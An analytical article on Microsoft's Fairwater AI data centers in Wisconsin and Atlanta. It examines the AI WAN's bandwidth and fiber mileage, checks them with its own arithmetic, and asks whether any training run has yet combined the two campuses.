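Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a series of AI data centers that share one design. The company introduced the first, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in September 2025. The second, Fairwater 2, is in Fayetteville, Georgia, where the data center company QTS built it for Microsoft. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a standard Fairwater as two buildings: one for ordinary computers and storage, and a two-story one with about 300 MW of power and more than 150,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs.

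Microsoft built the second campus so far from the first because of land and power. Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud and AI business, wrote in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. He also wrote that the Atlanta grid is reliable enough for Microsoft to run the GPUs there without backup generators or batteries. He put the site's potential availability at 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes without power per year. In a synchronous run, each power cut in Atlanta would also interrupt training in Wisconsin.

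The GPUs exchange data over three kinds of network. Within a rack, 72 GPUs communicate at 1.8 TB/s. Between racks, each GPU has an 800 Gb/s connection. The AI WAN, a dedicated optical network between the campuses, has far less capacity per GPU. If 150,000 GPUs shared the 300 Tb/s that Ontiveros and colleagues reported for it, each would have 2 Gb/s, or 1/400 of its speed between racks. A link like that suits data parallelism, but not tensor parallelism or the other methods that developers keep inside one building.

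In September, Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* had already described the purpose of the AI WAN as large-scale training across "geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business). *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft feature that accompanied the announcement in November, went further, quoting general manager Alistair Speirs on "a network of sites supporting that one job." Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, described what amounts to synchronous training. Microsoft therefore seems to have intended the campuses to exchange gradients at every step, though it did not say so outright.

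Microsoft also wrote that sites working together would finish jobs in weeks instead of several months. Combining these two campuses would not be enough to do that. In July 2026, Atlanta had the computing power of about 769,000 H100 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and Wisconsin had that of about 446,000, according to its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Adding Wisconsin to a training run in Atlanta would make the run at most 58% faster, cutting it from 90 days to 57, for example. Microsoft may have been counting later sites as well, or comparing Fairwater with its older clusters.

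### 120,000 miles of fiber

In its announcement, Microsoft put the network at 120,000 miles of fiber, about 170 times the distance between the campuses. The figure is so large because it covers fiber across the United States and almost certainly counts every strand separately. A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand, so a 10-mile cable with 200 strands contains 2,000 fiber miles.

Microsoft's two accounts differ on how much of the fiber is new. In *Infinite scale*, Guthrie wrote that the company had delivered over 120,000 "new fiber miles" in the last year. In the accompanying feature, Microsoft wrote that it had built some of the cables for the AI network and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. Both accounts can be true if Guthrie meant fiber new to the network rather than newly laid.

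According to the feature, the 120,000 miles also increased Microsoft's total fiber mileage by more than 25% in one year. If all of them were new to the total, Microsoft previously had fewer than 480,000 miles. But the repurposed fiber should already have been in the earlier total, unless Microsoft counts only fiber in use.

The mileage provides a rough check on the bandwidth figures. Long-distance links use fibers in pairs, one for each direction, and each fiber carries many wavelengths of light at once. Patel and colleagues gave 20 to 60 Tb/s as typical for a pair, and about 122 Tb/s for a system with 152 wavelengths at 800 Gb/s each. At the typical rates, a 300 Tb/s link needs 5 to 15 pairs. Over 700 miles, those pairs contain 7,000 to 21,000 miles of fiber, less than a fifth of Microsoft's total.

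A 10 Pb/s link would need 83 fiber pairs even at the highest rate. That comes to about 116,000 fiber miles, nearly all the fiber Microsoft announced for the country. At typical rates, it would take at least twice as much. The announced fiber could therefore have connected several regions at 300 Tb/s, but connecting them all at 10 Pb/s would take much more.

### Bandwidth between the buildings and between the campuses

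Microsoft gave no bandwidth for the link to Wisconsin in either of its November accounts. Its one public figure comes from a tour of Fairwater 2 that Guthrie and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel. In the published interview, *Satya Nadella*, Guthrie said that Fairwater 4, then under construction nearby, would "also be on that one petabit network". The AI WAN would then connect the site to Wisconsin.

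The petabit figure, presumably one petabit per second, is therefore for the short connection between Fairwater 2 and Fairwater 4, which are probably on the same campus. Ontiveros and colleagues reported a second Fairwater under construction in Atlanta, and Epoch AI lists two pairs of buildings there.

Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote on the day of the announcement that Microsoft planned to connect its major AI regions over the AI WAN at more than 300 Tb/s, with the ability to scale to above 10 Pb/s. These figures are plans for the whole network, not measurements of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft gave no bandwidth figure when it announced in June 2026 that the first Wisconsin facility was fully operational.

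The table compares these figures with those Patel and colleagues considered reasonable in 2024. The times are for their example of a 400 TB exchange.

| Connection | Projected in 2024 | Reported in November 2025 | Time to send 400 TB, projected | Time to send 400 TB, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a region | 5 Pb/s | 1 Pb/s (Guthrie) | 0.64 s | 3.2 s |
| Between regions, planned | 1 Pb/s | 300 Tb/s (Ontiveros and colleagues) | 3.2 s | 10.7 s |
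| Between regions, after expansion | 1 Pb/s | 10 Pb/s (Ontiveros and colleagues) | 3.2 s | 0.32 s |

Within a region, the reported bandwidth is a fifth of the projection. Between regions, the planned bandwidth starts at about a third of the projection and could eventually reach ten times as much. Patel and colleagues described what companies could build in the near future but gave no date, so the lower figures a year later do not prove them wrong.

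The comparison is also rough. The projection within a region was for links between separate campuses, while Guthrie was probably talking about buildings on one campus. SemiAnalysis both made the projection and reported the later AI WAN figures, so the two are not independent. The ratios also hold only if everyone counted capacity the same way, for example in one direction rather than both.

For models of known size, 300 Tb/s is plenty. Sending the 32-terabit gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about 0.1 seconds. But Microsoft wrote that it designed the Fairwater network to support training models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 200 trillion parameters has a gradient of 400 TB, which would take 10.7 seconds to send at 300 Tb/s. That is more than twice as long as the whole training step in Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW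 run. To train such a model at both campuses, Microsoft would need much more bandwidth, longer steps or less frequent synchronization.

Round-trip time is less of a problem. Light in fiber takes at least 11 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles and back. Real cable routes are longer than a straight line, and in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn the measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, roughly twice the minimum for the distance. The same ratio would give about 24 milliseconds between Wisconsin and Atlanta. NVIDIA's test lost little speed, so a similar delay should not prevent synchronous training if the campuses exchange gradients only once per step.

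### Whether a training run has used the link

On the day of the announcement, only the Atlanta campus was running. It had started in October 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the first phase in Wisconsin was "still not operational", more than two years after construction began. Microsoft started up the equipment there in April 2026. On June 23, Microsoft (2026) announced that the Wisconsin facility was fully operational and called it the world's most powerful supercomputer, but did not mention a training run with Atlanta.

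The two campuses therefore could not have trained a frontier model together for at least five months after Microsoft presented them as a single system. Atlanta could have worked with other sites in the meantime, since Guthrie wrote that it was also connected to Microsoft's earlier AI supercomputers, but Microsoft has not reported a training run that combined them.

No developer has since said publicly that it trained a model across Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's recent models did not need both campuses. The company trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 GPUs in a single network, probably in Arizona, according to Lockwood's *mai 1*. It trained the next model for 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. That is about a tenth of the GPUs in one Fairwater building.

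OpenAI is the more likely candidate, because it needs larger runs and Ontiveros and colleagues described the Wisconsin facility as fully dedicated to it. But OpenAI trained both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Texas. It could have started an unannounced run across the Fairwater campuses, since training takes months and developers do not always say where they trained a model.

Microsoft has not published a speed test of the long link either. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), published on a Microsoft site in June 2026, reports that Azure completed a standard test based on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in just over seven minutes, using one cluster of 8,192 GPUs. Microsoft could repeat the test with half the GPUs at each campus, as NVIDIA did in its own test, and the difference in time would show how much the link slows training.

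### What else the link is for

During the tour, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Microsoft was betting on a future model so large that training it would take two regions. Nadella answered that the goal was to combine the computing power of several sites for a large training job. He also said of Atlanta and Wisconsin, "You literally run a training job with all of them getting aggregated." The building he was standing in was not yet full of servers, and the first phase in Wisconsin had not opened, so he was probably describing what the design allows.

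In the same answer, Nadella said that Microsoft would also use the sites to generate data and for inference, which means running finished models for users, and that they would not serve a single workload forever. Each campus can do either task by itself, and the AI WAN would then carry data sets and copies of models instead of gradients. Guthrie wrote that the network lets Microsoft assign different kinds of work to whichever sites have free GPUs. Microsoft therefore has a use for the link even if nobody ever trains one model over it, so heavy traffic between the campuses would not be evidence of a multi-site run.

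The case for combining the two campuses may also weaken as Wisconsin grows. Epoch AI projected in July 2026 that the Wisconsin campus would reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, with nearly six times the computing power of Atlanta. Adding Atlanta to a Wisconsin run would then increase its computing power by only about 17%, which might not justify the extra complexity.

But that growth could come later than Epoch AI expects. It estimated that the second Wisconsin building would open in February 2027, while Microsoft has scheduled its second facility for 2028. Epoch AI also assumed nine more buildings after the second, but in October 2026 local planners backed a revised plan with fewer buildings and more than 5.8 million square feet, according to Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*. Microsoft is also building Fairwater sites elsewhere, and a run that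 combined several of them would gain more than one that added only Atlanta.

### Russinovich's remark about regions

Russinovich said in November 2025 that developers would need to train across multiple regions, and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because they had not reached Microsoft's scale. His statement seems at first to contradict Google's account of Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5.

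The accounts are consistent if Russinovich meant regions literally. Microsoft counts more than 400 data centers in 70 regions, an average of nearly six per region, so a company can use several data centers within one region. The Google sites that Patel and colleagues considered suitable for joint training are within about 80 km of each other, and OpenAI's clusters may have been in neighboring buildings. A round trip over such distances takes less than a millisecond, and the fiber is much cheaper because it needs less trenching and fewer amplifiers.

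This reading depends on facts that Google and OpenAI have not disclosed. If Ultra's sites were in different regions, Google had already trained a model across regions, which Russinovich said nobody had needed to do. NVIDIA's test also crossed regions, but it was small, and NVIDIA split the GPUs between two cities to test the method, not because one city lacked room. Russinovich was talking about runs too large for any one region, and Microsoft has not yet reported such a run.
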